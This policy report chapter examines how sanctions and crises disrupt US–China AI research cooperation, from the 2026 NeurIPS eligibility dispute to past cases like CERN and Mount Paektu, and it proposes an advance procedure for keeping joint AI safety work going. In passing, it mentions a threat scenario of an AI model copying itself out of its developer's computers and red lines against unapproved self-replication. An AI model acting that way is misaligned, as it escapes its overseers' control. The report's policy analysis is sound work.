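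Success with a small model would also leave two harder problems unsolved. A company like OpenAI or DeepSeek would not send a thousand copies of its best model to Singapore or Switzerland, so in real inspections the repeat runs would have to take place inside the company's own data centre, on equipment that both sides had sealed. The second problem is that the method checks only the training runs that a developer declares. A developer could submit an honest record of one model and train another in a building unknown to the inspectors. To find that building, inspectors would need to track chips or electricity use, and a trial with a harmless model at a neutral site cannot show whether a government would let them.

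## What happens to joint research when sanctions or a crisis intervene?

Scientists from rival states need somewhere to publish their joint research. In March 2026, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, announced rules that appeared to shut out many Chinese organisations because they were on American sanctions lists. Four days later, the organisers apologised and changed the rules.

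### The NeurIPS dispute

The foundation that runs NeurIPS is a Californian non-profit, so it has to follow American law even though this December's conference is in Sydney. On March 23 it published a handbook for authors. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026) reproduces the original wording, which described peer review, editing and publishing as "services" that American law barred the foundation from providing to anyone representing a sanctioned institution. NeurIPS would therefore not accept their papers.

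The handbook linked to a search tool run by the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the part of the US Treasury that administers sanctions. Eduardo Baptista of Reuters reports that NeurIPS had previously excluded only organisations on the Treasury's list of blocked persons, known as the SDN list. The search tool also covers other lists, including one of companies, such as Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, that the American government connects with the Chinese military. Americans may not trade these companies' shares, but the ban does not stop them from reviewing a Huawei engineer's paper.

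It was unclear who else the rule excluded. WIRED's *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics* reports that the database also included the Commerce Department's Entity List, although the Treasury's tool normally covers only the Treasury's own lists. The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026) names Harbin Institute of Technology and Beihang University as Chinese institutions under some form of American sanction. A professor at either university could reasonably have concluded that "sanctioned institutions" included hers. The Chinese researcher Wang Feiyue put the number of excluded Chinese organisations at more than 800.

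On March 25 the China Computer Federation called on Chinese computer scientists to stop submitting papers to NeurIPS and reviewing for it. Guangming Daily reports that the federation also threatened to drop NeurIPS from its list of recommended conferences. Two days later, the China Association for Science and Technology's *Statement* (2026) ended travel grants for the conference. The association would also stop counting that year's NeurIPS papers as major achievements when scientists applied for its funding, but Chinese scientific societies could still assess the papers themselves.

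Researchers elsewhere objected as well. WIRED counted at least six scholars who publicly turned down posts as area chairs, who supervise reviewers. One of them, Nan Jiang of the University of Illinois, asked why NeurIPS was the only major machine learning conference with such a policy.

NeurIPS could not easily ignore a Chinese boycott. About half the papers at its 2025 conference involved researchers with a Chinese academic background, according to an Economist analysis cited by WIRED. Tsinghua University appeared on 390 papers, more than any other institution. The conference also depends on over 20,000 volunteer reviewers.

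NeurIPS (2026) apologised on March 27, hours after the association's statement. It said the search tool covered far more than the law required and blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers. That explanation may be true, but the protests probably sped up the correction. The current rule, NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, excludes organisations and people on the SDN list, along with anyone NeurIPS "reasonably believes represents or is affiliated with" them. Huawei's researchers can submit papers again. The corrected page still wrongly places OFAC in the State Department, which suggests that conference organisers have little experience with sanctions law.

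The Wire China reports that the science association kept its measures in place after the apology, and that Chinese scientific bodies approached the organisers of domestic AI conferences about becoming more competitive. A former area chair said many of his colleagues had decided not to submit papers because submitting might look "politically incorrect" and harm their careers. The rule lasted four days, but it gave some Chinese researchers a reason to stay away for a year, by which time the pressure was coming from within China.

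### What American rules allow in publishing

The Berman Amendment, which Congress passed in 1988, prevents the president from using sanctions to ban imports or exports of "informational materials" such as books, films and journal articles. OFAC, the US Treasury office that administers sanctions, has interpreted this exemption narrowly, to cover finished work but not help with writing or substantially improving it.

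The difference caused trouble for the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an American society that publishes many technical journals. IEEE Spectrum's *U.S. Treasury Department Issues Free Press Ruling* (2004) traces the problem to a bank that queried one of the society's transactions in 2001. IEEE then limited the services it offered authors in countries under American embargo. A few other publishers did the same, but Physics Today's *US government backs off from imposing restrictions on publishers* reports that most, though subject to the same law, carried on because they thought the government had no power over editing.

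In April 2004, OFAC told IEEE that ordinary peer review needed no licence (OFAC 2004). Reviewers could point out mistakes, ask for more data and suggest a different analysis, as long as the author decided what to change. Editors could correct grammar and format equations. OFAC did not extend this permission to collaboration that led to co-authorship "or the equivalent thereof". An American reviewer could therefore point out a gap in an Iranian mathematician's proof, but could not repair it with her and become a co-author.

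PEN America's *First Amendment problems remain in wake of latest OFAC pronouncement* objected that the letter approved one publisher's methods but gave other publishers no assurance. Later in 2004, OFAC's *Cuban Assets Control Regulations, Sudanese Sanctions Regulations, Iranian Transactions Regulations* created general licences, which are standing permissions that nobody has to apply for. These let Americans collaborate on publications with authors in Cuba, Sudan and Iran and edit their work substantially. The licences did not cover dealings with the three countries' governments, but OFAC did not count universities and research institutes as part of a government.

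The licences also excluded software development. That would matter a great deal in AI, where a paper about a safety test and the program that runs the test are usually part of the same project. Scientists could write the paper together under the licence but would need separate permission to write the program.

It is still unclear whether NeurIPS must reject a paper from an organisation on the SDN list. NeurIPS considers reviewing such a paper "strictly prohibited". The 2004 letter supports the opposite view, since it also allowed IEEE to publish articles from "an author with whom transactions are otherwise prohibited". But OFAC issued newer guidance in 2016, and *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* notes that no court has ruled on whether peer review is a forbidden service. A conference also gives authors more than a journal does, including a stage and an audience. In a 2024 settlement, OFAC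 accepted that blocked people could speak at certain public events, but only under narrow conditions that ruled out payments and technical assistance.

Export controls are clearer. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) treats a manuscript as published when its author sends it to reviewers or to the organisers of an open conference, intending to make it public, and published work generally falls outside the Commerce Department's rules. Institutions have still overreacted to these rules. When the department put Huawei on its Entity List in May 2019, IEEE barred the company's staff from some peer review. Caixin's *IEEE reverses restrictions on Huawei peer review participation* (2019) reports that IEEE lifted the ban within about a week, after the department clarified the rules. IEEE said it had wanted to protect its volunteers from legal risk.

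A conference's lawyers have little reason to risk accepting a paper from Harbin, because OFAC can impose a heavy fine even for an accidental violation, while wrongly rejecting the paper breaks no law. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born researcher at King's College London, told The Transmitter (*Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*, 2026) that NeurIPS could at least have said whether it had asked OFAC for an exemption.

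### The listing of the Beijing Academy

On March 25, 2025, the Commerce Department added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence to the Entity List, accusing it of seeking American technology to support China's military modernisation. The academy, a non-profit institute founded in 2018 with government backing, rejected the accusation.

It was also one of the main Chinese hosts for discussions of AI safety. In March 2024 it had helped organise the Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where scientists proposed "red lines" for AI, including that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. The Wire China predicted that the listing would make it harder for countries to work together on AI's risks.

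As with Huawei, the listing lets Americans talk to the academy's scientists but requires a licence to send them controlled items, including technical data. An American laboratory could therefore publish a safety test online, where the academy's scientists could read it. Rivals would most need to discuss the most sensitive tests in private, but if a test was too dangerous to publish, the laboratory would probably need a licence to share it privately.

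The dialogue continued, with other Chinese institutions hosting the scientists in Shanghai in July 2025. Yoshua Bengio and Richard Sutton, who both work in Canada, spoke at the academy's conference that June. The academy's replacement in Singapore's testing exercise also suggests that organisers can often find another partner. However, they lose the working relationships that the first partner had built, and the new partner could be listed too.

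The wider decline in cooperation began well before the listing. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney told The Wire China that joint AI research between the two countries peaked in 2019. American scientists also blamed visa restrictions for the decline, along with the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage that ended up targeting mostly scholars of Chinese heritage.

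The Commerce Department has tried to limit this effect in international standards work. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Standards-Related Activities and the Export Administration Regulations* (2024) revised the rules so that fear of breaking export controls would not keep companies out. The revision lets Americans share certain technology with listed organisations while developing a standard. Working on a common testing standard may therefore be legally safer than running the same test together.

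### Four projects that faced a crisis

Outside AI, governments have handled similar problems in very different ways.

| Project | What happened | What decided the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| CERN and Russia | Most cooperation ended in November 2024 | CERN's member states voted not to renew an expiring agreement |
| Arctic Council | Work stopped in March 2022 and partly resumed | Seven governments stayed away; later all eight approved a restart in writing |
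| International Space Station | Cooperation continued | American export rules left room for it, and the partners depended on each other's equipment |
| Mount Paektu, North Korea | Research continued, with delays | A UN resolution let the British government vouch for the project |

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 caused the first three crises. Within two weeks, governments and universities across Europe had cut most of their official ties with Russian science. Hudson, Harayama and colleagues (2022) found in *The conduct of science in times of war* that there was no coordinated public debate behind these decisions. Most institutions ended formal partnerships but let individual scientists keep corresponding with Russian colleagues.

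CERN suspended Russia's observer status on March 8, 2022, but let Russian scientists continue their experiments. Its five-year cooperation agreement with Russia would have renewed automatically in 2024, but CERN's member states decided to give notice, and the agreement ended on November 30, 2024. Several hundred scientists at Russian institutes lost their access. The long delay gave their colleagues time to take over equipment and software that the Russians had maintained.

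CERN kept a separate agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, despite Ukrainian objections. The institute is near Moscow, but it is an international organisation with several member states, so CERN's decision on Russia did not automatically apply to it. Some of the institute's scientists in Russia could therefore continue their work at CERN.

The Arctic Council paused its work in 2022, although no sanctions law required it to. Russia held the chair, and the other seven members refused to attend meetings in Russia. That June they resumed projects without Russian participation. After Norway took over the chair in May 2023, the eight governments agreed by written procedure on how the scientific working groups could resume, and online meetings followed in 2024. Agreement was much easier because ministers did not have to be photographed with a Russian minister. The pause still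 damaged research on the Arctic, where Russia has about half the coastline.

The space station had better legal protection. On the day of the invasion, the United States announced that it would refuse most licences to export advanced technology to Russia but would consider applications for "government space cooperation" case by case. The partners also had a practical reason to continue, because Russian engines helped keep the station in orbit and the Russian section drew much of its electricity from American solar panels. In July 2022 the two space agencies agreed to carry each other's crew members without payment. Two countries sharing an AI testbed would not depend on each other this way, because either could disconnect without endangering its own people.

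The volcano project operated under much harsher sanctions. Since 2011, British and other foreign scientists have studied Mount Paektu, on North Korea's border with China, with North Korean and Chinese colleagues. After a North Korean nuclear test in 2016, UN Security Council Resolution 2321 banned scientific and technical cooperation with the country, with two exceptions. A UN committee could approve a project, or a government could notify the committee that a project outside the most sensitive fields would not help North Korea's weapons programmes. *Science and sanctions* (Hammond, 2023) describes how Britain used the second exception and the research continued.

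James Hammond, who helped lead the work, says it achieved all its scientific goals. His judgement is not independent, but the team did publish several papers with its North Korean colleagues. He thinks they would have lost years of trust-building if the work had been interrupted for long.

In each case, much depended on what would happen if nobody made a decision. CERN's agreement would have renewed automatically, so opponents of cooperation had to act to end it. The ban would have ended the Mount Paektu project, so the project's supporters had to persuade the British government to act. The Arctic Council needed consensus to restart, so every member, including Russia, had a veto.

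### Where projects fail

Money is often the first problem, because a bank can refuse a legal payment without explaining why. No bank would transfer money to any North Korean organisation, so Hammond's team had to bring cash. When North Korea closed its borders during the pandemic, the team could no longer cover its partners' expenses. Iran also had difficulty transferring money to SESAME. The space agencies' exchange of seats avoided the problem because neither agency had to pay the other.

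Equipment causes longer delays. Hammond's project took 18 months to get from funding to its first experiments, mostly because of talks with the British and American governments. By 2023 the team had made 16 requests for licences or exemptions. Officials refused to let the team take induction coils, which measure magnetic fields and can help find submarines. A later licence did not even allow laptops. Joint AI research would face a similar problem with advanced chips.

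Travel restrictions can affect people who are not under sanctions. Since August 2019, the United States has barred anyone who has visited North Korea since March 2011 from using its visa waiver system. A British volcanologist who goes to Pyongyang for a week therefore needs a visa to attend any later conference in America. Hammond reports that this makes it harder to find scientists willing to go. The same rule would deter AI researchers even more, because so many AI conferences and companies are American.

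There is less evidence about data transfer. Hammond does not describe it as a major obstacle, though he cites research on scientists in Sudan who struggled to obtain even free software and its updates. Volcanologists can do most of their work with measurements that have no military use, but AI researchers mainly exchange software, models and data. Legal limits on transferring these could therefore stop an AI project even after researchers had solved its other problems.

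A scientist's affiliation can suddenly become an obstacle to publication. Machine Heart's *ICLR Retracts Oral Acceptance Over Sanctions* (2026), which relies on a social media post, reports that the AI conference ICLR accepted a paper in January 2026 but rejected it in April after the organisers noticed that an online version named a Russian institute on the US SDN sanctions list. The reviewers could not have known, because ICLR hides authors' affiliations during review. CERN had a milder problem after Russia invaded Ukraine. For almost a year, its largest experiments posted papers without the usual author lists because members could not agree on whether to name Russian institutes. They eventually listed the scientists without their institutes.

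Fear for an institution's reputation can stop a project that has every licence it needs. Hammond had to reassure his university, Imperial College London, that working with North Koreans would not harm its reputation. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, helped by agreeing to sign the research agreements. In the United States, no law forbids giving a talk on published research at a Chinese university, but Ren Mengye of New York University told The Wire China that people now worry about whether they should even give a talk there.

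### The case for stopping

Some people would see these failures as a sign that sanctions are working. Governments impose sanctions to punish a country for what it has done, and exempting scientists weakens the punishment. Hudson and colleagues report the argument that a country which sanctions Russian bankers and athletes has no good reason to spare Russian researchers. Supporters of cutting ties also hoped that isolated scientists would put pressure on the Kremlin. Some Russian institutions had themselves backed the war, and the European University Association suspended 12 universities after their rectors signed a statement in favour of it.

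China also suspends useful cooperation to show how seriously it takes a dispute. After Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, it suspended climate talks as well as military contacts with the United States, although China suffers from climate change too.

Military links are a stronger reason to stop some projects. Harbin Institute of Technology and Beihang University both do extensive defence research, and a method for controlling swarms of delivery drones could also control armed ones. Van Langenhove and Piaget, in *Leveraging Science Diplomacy in Times of Conflict*, oppose cutting scientific ties in general but accept that such dangers are real. They mention a Dutch-led AI project with Huawei funding that caused alarm because its results might help the Chinese authorities monitor Uyghurs. The US government has not published detailed evidence against the Beijing Academy, so outsiders cannot judge how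 strong that case is. The academy's work on safety does not rule out military ties.

It is much less clear whether isolation works. Hammond compared papers from 2021 and 2022 on permafrost, the frozen ground that covers more than 60% of Russia. The number of papers with Russian authors fell by 19% among those funded by countries that had cut ties with Russia, but rose by 32% among those with Chinese funding. One year of figures from one field is limited evidence, and the pandemic and the war itself may have affected them. But this is the pattern one would expect if Russian scientists had replaced some Western partners with Chinese ones. In AI, a Chinese laboratory cut off from American partners would also have many capable colleagues at home.

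How much joint research a restriction needs to block therefore depends on its purpose. If the United States wants to keep advanced chips from the Chinese military, it gains nothing by blocking a shared definition of an AI incident. If it wants to deny a Chinese institute respectability, even a harmless joint paper defeats that purpose. Officials rarely say which they intend, so universities and conferences have to guess.

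Reviewing every project separately would reduce the guesswork, but Hammond thinks this is practical only for a country like North Korea, whose scientists published 38 papers with American co-authors between 2012 and 2022. Russian scientists published 5,736 with Americans in 2022 alone. He concludes that blanket bans were arguably the only feasible choice in Russia's case. That seems too pessimistic, because the United States treated government space cooperation differently from other exports on the first day of the war. To do so, officials had to decide which kind of work they wanted to be able to continue, but they did not have to examine every Russian project.

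## Could rivals agree in advance which joint AI work continues under sanctions?

The organisers of NeurIPS had only a few days to work out what American sanctions required of them, during a Chinese boycott. Partners in a joint AI project could settle much of this before a crisis by adopting a procedure that sets out which activities continue, pause or end when sanctions or tensions arise, and who decides.

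Nobody seems to have published a complete procedure for agreeing in advance which joint AI work continues under sanctions, but some proposals cover parts of one. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) comes closest. It proposes that a public authority write a set of scenarios, such as a model copying itself out of its developer's computers. AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would each file an "if–then" plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. A company that failed to act as promised could lose a bond. The proposal is for AI accidents rather than sanctions, and it relies on a public authority, which two rival governments do not share.

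Most work on sanctions is about sciences other than AI. In *Global geopolitics should not stall science* (Mauduit, 2025), a comment in *Nature*, Jean-Christophe Mauduit and James Hammond of the Mount Paektu project ask governments to fully consider the effect on research whenever they impose sanctions. They also want funders, universities and national academies to build collaborations that can survive sudden changes in the rules. In 2022 Science|Business, a research news service, published a call for a global agreement on how scientists can keep working during a conflict without helping an aggressor. Society Speaks' *Contingency Frameworks for Future U.S.-China Cooperation on AI Assurance and Security* (2026) summarises a plan for AI, but the plan is meant to keep future cooperation possible rather than protect existing projects.

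### How a procedure would work

The partners would start by listing their activities and deciding what happens to each under different kinds of disruption, because an export-control listing, a payment ban and a diplomatic quarrel obstruct different things. Here is an invented list for a joint testbed in a neutral country.

| Activity | A partner goes on an export-control list | A government bans payments to a partner | Relations worsen, but no law changes |
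|---|---|---|---|
| Governments warn each other of AI accidents | Continue | Continue | Continue |
| Teams compare results from published tests | Continue | Continue | Continue |
| Teams exchange unpublished test code | Pause until licensed | Continue, if free of charge and lawful | Continue |
| Both teams use the host's computers | Pause while lawyers check | Continue, if the host pays | Continue |
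| Scientists visit each other | Continue, without controlled material | Continue, each side paying its own costs | Move online |
| One side sends the other advanced chips | End | Pause | Pause |

Bucknall and colleagues judged protocols and verification research safer for rivals to share than evaluations or infrastructure, and their ranking is a good guide to which work should continue longest. But the partners should classify individual tasks rather than whole fields, because one field can contain both harmless and dangerous work. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) points out that developers could use a test of a model's hacking ability to train a model that is better at hacking. The partners should therefore pause joint work on that test in a crisis, even if they continue work on a test for whether models invent facts.

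The partners would also list the events that start a review. These should be easy to observe, such as a new entry on a named government list, a bank's refusal to make a payment, or evidence that someone has copied protected files. A vague trigger such as "a serious deterioration in relations" would let either side stop the project whenever it liked. The partners have to name the government lists because there are so many. In July 2026 the Pentagon added Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong universities to a list of foreign institutions that it accuses of "problematic activities". According to China Daily's *US urged to end research cooperation curbs* (2026), 88 of the 130 institutions on the list are Chinese. The Pentagon's list is not an export-control list, so a new entry should start a review but not automatically pause any work.

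Someone then has to decide quickly. The partners could appoint a panel of three, with one member from each side and one from the host country. It might have 72 hours to make a temporary ruling and 30 days to make a full one. The rules should state what happens if the panel misses a deadline, since the outcomes at CERN and the Arctic Council depended heavily on what would happen if nobody acted. A sensible default is to continue accident warnings and pause everything else the new restriction affects.

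The panel also needs officials who can answer its questions. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that leaders who endorse AI talks will get "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can set thresholds and authorise the next steps. The procedure should name a contact and a substitute from another agency, because a single office could close. China IPR's *The Revised US-China Science and Technology Agreement* (2025) cites newspaper reports from April 2025 that the US State Department would close the office responsible for its bilateral science agreements.

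None of this helps if continuing would break the law, so the partners need legal permission. The best kind is a standing licence, which permits a defined activity before anyone knows which partner will need it. The US Commerce Department issued a similar licence for Huawei in May 2019, within days of putting the company on the Entity List. This temporary general licence let Americans keep existing Huawei networks running, tell the company about security flaws and work with it on standards for 5G phone networks. The department renewed it several times and, when it expired in August 2020, replaced it with a narrower permission for security research. Partners in an AI project would want a similar licence drafted before any of them is listed.

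American permission alone might not be enough. A 2021 Chinese law bars people and organisations from helping to carry out foreign sanctions that China considers discriminatory. A university with a campus in Shanghai could break American law by continuing a project and Chinese law by stopping it. So both governments would have to approve the list of activities, including those that would pause.

Custody means deciding who holds the data and equipment during a pause. In 2019 China cut off access to American-funded coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024). Mauduit and Hammond report that an EU-funded Arctic network lost the data from 21 of its 94 monitoring stations after Russia invaded Ukraine. Partners in an AI testbed could avoid such losses by giving each side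 a monthly copy of the agreed results. The host would own the machines and lock sensitive material, such as saved models, with a key that works only if both sides enter their half.

The last part covers how work resumes. If the government removes the restriction, paused work should restart after a short technical check that nobody has altered the stored files, unless a partner objects in writing. Written consent worked for the Arctic Council. A pause also needs a time limit, perhaps a year, after which the host returns each side's property and the scientists can look for other work.

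### The US–China science agreement

The United States and China already have an agreement with some of these parts. Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed the Science and Technology Agreement in 1979, and it grew to about 30 protocols and 40 sub-agreements on subjects from farming to nuclear safety. It survived the Tiananmen Square crackdown in 1989 and the bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade, but disputes over technology nearly ended it. It lapsed in August 2024, after two six-month extensions, while negotiators were still arguing over new terms. The two governments signed a five-year renewal on December 13 and backdated it to the day the old agreement expired, according to VOA's *US, China sign 5-year amended agreement on science and technology cooperation*.

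To renew the agreement, the two governments had to narrow it considerably. The old version also encouraged cooperation between universities, while the new one covers only work between the two governments (CSIS, *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete*). The new agreement is limited to basic research, and a State Department official gave earthquake sensor data as an example (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). The department said the agreement did not "facilitate the development of critical and emerging technologies". *Sino-U.S. Tech Pact Renewed* (Lan, 2024), a Chinese account, lists artificial intelligence and semiconductors among the excluded fields.

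The safeguards are a more useful model than the scope. When an American agency proposes a project, the State Department reviews it, and then a wider group of agencies led by the White House does the same. The South China Morning Post reports that this review applies to current projects as well as new ones. There is a mechanism for settling disputes, and either government can cancel a project if the other acts in bad faith. Each side also promises its "best efforts" to let the other's staff and equipment enter and leave promptly, and neither should arbitrarily stop a visiting scientist from going home. An annex provides for exchanges of government data.

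These provisions cover vetting, disputes and some of the custody problem, but not what happens to a project when one government sanctions a participant. The agreement is not a treaty, and activities under it remain subject to each country's laws, so an export-control listing would take priority. CSIS considers the spread of export controls one of the main obstacles to using the agreement.

Negotiators could argue that a shared definition of an AI accident does not "develop" AI and therefore belongs under the existing agreement. That would save time, but it would be a fragile basis for cooperation, because opponents in Congress could reasonably complain that officials had promised to keep AI out of it. A separate AI text that borrows the existing agreement's safeguards would be easier to defend.

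### Standing exemptions and university rules

The United States and China have both accepted a standing exemption from sanctions for humanitarian aid. In December 2022 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 2664, which lets the UN, aid organisations and their partners make payments and deliver goods that a UN asset freeze would otherwise block. Aid workers no longer have to wait for a special exemption each time the council freezes someone's assets. The United States and Ireland proposed the resolution, China voted for it, and only India abstained. Within two weeks, the US Treasury added similar general licences to many of its own sanctions programmes.

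Some governments feared that terrorists would divert the aid, so the council at first applied the exemption to its sanctions on Islamic State and al-Qaeda for only two years. It renewed the exemption for those sanctions in 2024. A two-year trial would also suit AI research, because sceptics could see how scientists used the exemption before it became permanent.

The resolution itself would not protect an AI testbed, because it covers humanitarian work and applies to UN asset freezes, whereas the Entity List is American. The moral case also differs, since people may die within weeks if a bank blocks a payment for food, but a delayed AI experiment rarely has such consequences. The comparison works best for accident warnings, which are also urgent.

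Universities have more experience of sorting risky projects. Since 2019, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has given certain proposals involving China, Russia or Saudi Arabia an extra review. Senior staff consider issues such as national security, data and human rights, and can approve a project, ask for changes or refuse it. Canada's federal research funders have used a simpler test since 2024. They do not fund a project if it aims to advance a sensitive technology, such as AI, and any researcher on it has ties to a listed institution with military or security links.

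The Canadian test has the advantage that applicants can apply it themselves. It also separates research that advances AI from research that only uses it, so a biologist can use existing software to sort photographs. AI safety research is hard to classify this way, because a better test for dangerous behaviour may itself be an advance in AI. *Community Guidelines for Smart Openness in US Research Collaboration* (Wagner and Simon, 2026) proposes guidelines for American researchers more generally.

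Both examples were built mainly to decide whether to start a project or pay for it. A university whose partner has just been sanctioned needs a different set of questions:

1. Does the new restriction apply to this partner and this activity? If not, continue.
2. Does a licence or exemption cover the activity? If so, continue and keep a record of the reason.
3. Could the partners remove the restricted part, such as a payment or a piece of code, and still do something useful? If so, continue with the rest.
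4. Would a pause destroy data or put people in danger? If so, ask the government for an urgent licence. Otherwise, pause.

A lawyer could answer the first two questions for most projects in advance. Those answers would probably prevent more disruption than any diplomatic promise, because universities often stop work that the law allows.

### When a partner joins the Entity List

Suppose an American university and a Chinese institute run a testbed in Switzerland. They use small models and public text to compare ways of checking how a developer trained a model. They have adopted the procedure, and the Commerce Department has given them a standing licence for their test code. Then the department puts the Chinese institute on the Entity List.

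| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Day 1 | The university tells the panel. The Swiss host suspends the institute's access to unpublished code and American-made chips. Both teams keep working with published material on their own computers. |
| Day 2 | The host confirms that each side has its copy of the results, then locks the saved models. |
| Day 4 | The panel makes its temporary ruling. Comparisons of published results continue, joint use of the computers pauses, and the partners cancel a plan to send two chips to China. |
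| Day 14 | Lawyers report that the standing licence covers the test code and remote use of the host's machines. It does not cover a grading program that the Americans wrote after receiving the licence. |
| Day 30 | The panel lets the joint tests resume without the grading program. The university applies for a licence for it. |
| Day 180 | The department refuses. The teams grade the remaining answers by hand. |

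The partners lose a month of joint testing and two chips. Without the procedure, the university's lawyers would probably have told its scientists to stop everything on the first day, including work that needed no licence. The Chinese institute might have found another partner before the lawyers finished checking.

The standing licence is the weak point because American officials can withdraw it. They would be most tempted to do so if the reason for the listing concerned the testbed itself. If the Treasury froze the institute's assets instead, the partners would need Treasury permission as well, or most of the project would end.

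Beijing might also order its scientists to leave in protest. The procedure could let it object in a less damaging way, such as by withdrawing its officials from the project's public events while the technical work continued.

### How much longer would a project last?

A simple model gives an idea of what such a procedure might be worth. Suppose there is a 25% chance each year of a shock, such as a listing or a diplomatic crisis, and every shock ends the project. Its expected life, counting the year in which it ends, is:

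1 ÷ 0.25 = 4 years

Now suppose the procedure saves the project in 60% of shocks. Only the other 40% end it, so the chance of ending in any year falls to 0.25 × 0.40, or 10%, and the expected life becomes:

1 ÷ 0.10 = 10 years

| Shocks that the project survives | Chance that it ends each year | Expected life | Chance that it lasts more than five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 4 years | 24% |
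| 30% | 17.5% | 5.7 years | 38% |
| 60% | 10% | 10 years | 59% |
| 90% | 2.5% | 40 years | 88% |

The gains increase as the procedure improves. Going from no protection to 30% adds less than two years to a project's average life, but going from 60% to 90% adds thirty. Pauses reduce the benefit only slightly. At 60% protection, a project survives an average of 1.5 shocks before one ends it, so if each pause lasts six months, it loses an average of nine months of work in ten years.

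These numbers are all illustrative. Nobody has enough cases to estimate the 60%, and the four projects that survived or failed after earlier crises had little in common. The model also assumes that only sanctions can end a project, but a badly funded laboratory has more urgent problems. If a project has a separate 10% chance each year of running out of money or losing its leading scientists, an advance agreement raises its expected life only from 3.1 years to 5.3.

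Assuming that shocks are independent is probably also too optimistic. A confrontation over Taiwan could bring listings, payment bans and visa restrictions in the same month, and a procedure that could handle any one of them might fail against all three. The procedure would help mainly in ordinary disputes, which are also more frequent.

### Four objections

The most obvious objection is that domestic law overrides the agreement. A promise between laboratories cannot bind Congress, and even an official agreement may be worded in a way that lets a government avoid its commitments. China IPR notes that the English text of the renewed science agreement makes activities subject to each country's "laws and regulations", while the Chinese text uses a term for lower-ranking rules. It warns that minor Chinese rules could undermine the protections for intellectual property.

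A procedure can still help a lot within the law. For example, a legal opinion prepared in advance might have kept NeurIPS and IEEE from going further than the law required. The objection is much stronger if a government wants to ban the work, because the procedure can then only make the work end in a more orderly way.

Leaders also want to stay free to retaliate, as China did after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. Mengesha observes that AI companies similarly resist fixed triggers because ambiguity gives them more bargaining power. The best response is to leave leaders plenty to suspend, such as visits, ceremonies and new projects, while accident warnings continue for their own protection. Either side could still leave the whole arrangement with, say, 60 days' notice.

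This reply will not persuade a leader who wants to do real harm to the other state, because a harmless gesture would not achieve that. Chatham House recommends that governments give sanctions a limited, publicly stated goal from the beginning. This would help, because officials could then check whether stopping a joint project would serve that goal.

A third difficulty is that AI changes quickly, so a list could be out of date within a year. For example, the procedure might protect research into how models work internally, which looks like pure safety research. But RAND reports that such research has occasionally inspired more efficient designs, which could help Chinese developers who cannot buy the best chips.

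The partners could describe what each side receives instead of naming a technique. An entry such as "The inspectors receive one number for each check" would remain clear even if the method changed completely. Every entry could also expire after six months unless the panel renews it. Regular reviews would give opponents more chances to block the work, but waiting for a new agreement would be worse, since the last renewal of the science agreement took more than a year.

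Finally, protected projects might shelter military work. Before the science agreement's renewal, members of Congress accused China of using it to pursue military aims. One of their examples was a joint farming project with technology for analysing drone images, which helps farmers manage irrigation but could also help an army. An AI project would attract more suspicion, some of it justified.

The safest rule is to protect only work whose methods and results both sides are willing to publish. An army could read the results, as it could with any published paper, but it would gain no private access. The host could keep records of how scientists used its computers, and either side could pause an activity by showing the panel evidence of misuse. A serious drawback is that this rule would exclude private tests of whether a model can help make a biological weapon, which are among the tests rivals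 have most reason to compare. Governments would have to decide on those case by case.

### Who could adopt it?

The United States and China could adopt a short version. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a regular AI dialogue and set up an incident channel. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) reports that their armed forces will also conclude a memorandum as soon as possible on preventing crises and communicating during them. A rule that the incident channel stays open during any dispute would fit easily with these plans. It would also fill a gap, because in mid-November the two governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

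A bilateral agreement would be the most effective option, because only Washington and Beijing can issue the US and Chinese licences that a joint project would need. It would also be the most vulnerable, because if either leader suspends the AI dialogue, the officials responsible for the procedure may stop talking just when the partners need a decision. A neutral host and a deadline with a default outcome would reduce this risk.

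The European Union makes its own sanctions and export-control law, so it could write an exemption for defined AI safety work that would apply in all its member states. So far it has been cautious with China. *China, EU pushing ahead on joint research despite trade tensions* (Dang, 2026) reports that their research agreement for 2025 to 2027 covers climate and agriculture, much like the narrowed US-China agreement. ASEAN has no comparable power over sanctions. Its members could adopt standard contract terms for testbeds and offer to hold the data, but they could not exempt an American university from US law.

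The G20 would struggle to agree on the details. Turobov and colleagues, who are generally optimistic about the forum, accept that it adopts high-level principles because rivals such as the United States, China and Russia cannot easily agree on operational rules. Its members might promise to consider existing safety research when they impose new restrictions. Scientists could cite that promise to their governments, but it would not give them a licence to continue their work.

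When banks refuse legal payments, G20 finance ministers could help by asking their regulators to publish common guidance on how a bank can check that a research payment has a licence. Regulators in New York and Shanghai would each apply the guidance under their own law, and banks would be more likely to process a joint laboratory's routine payments, such as its electricity bill.
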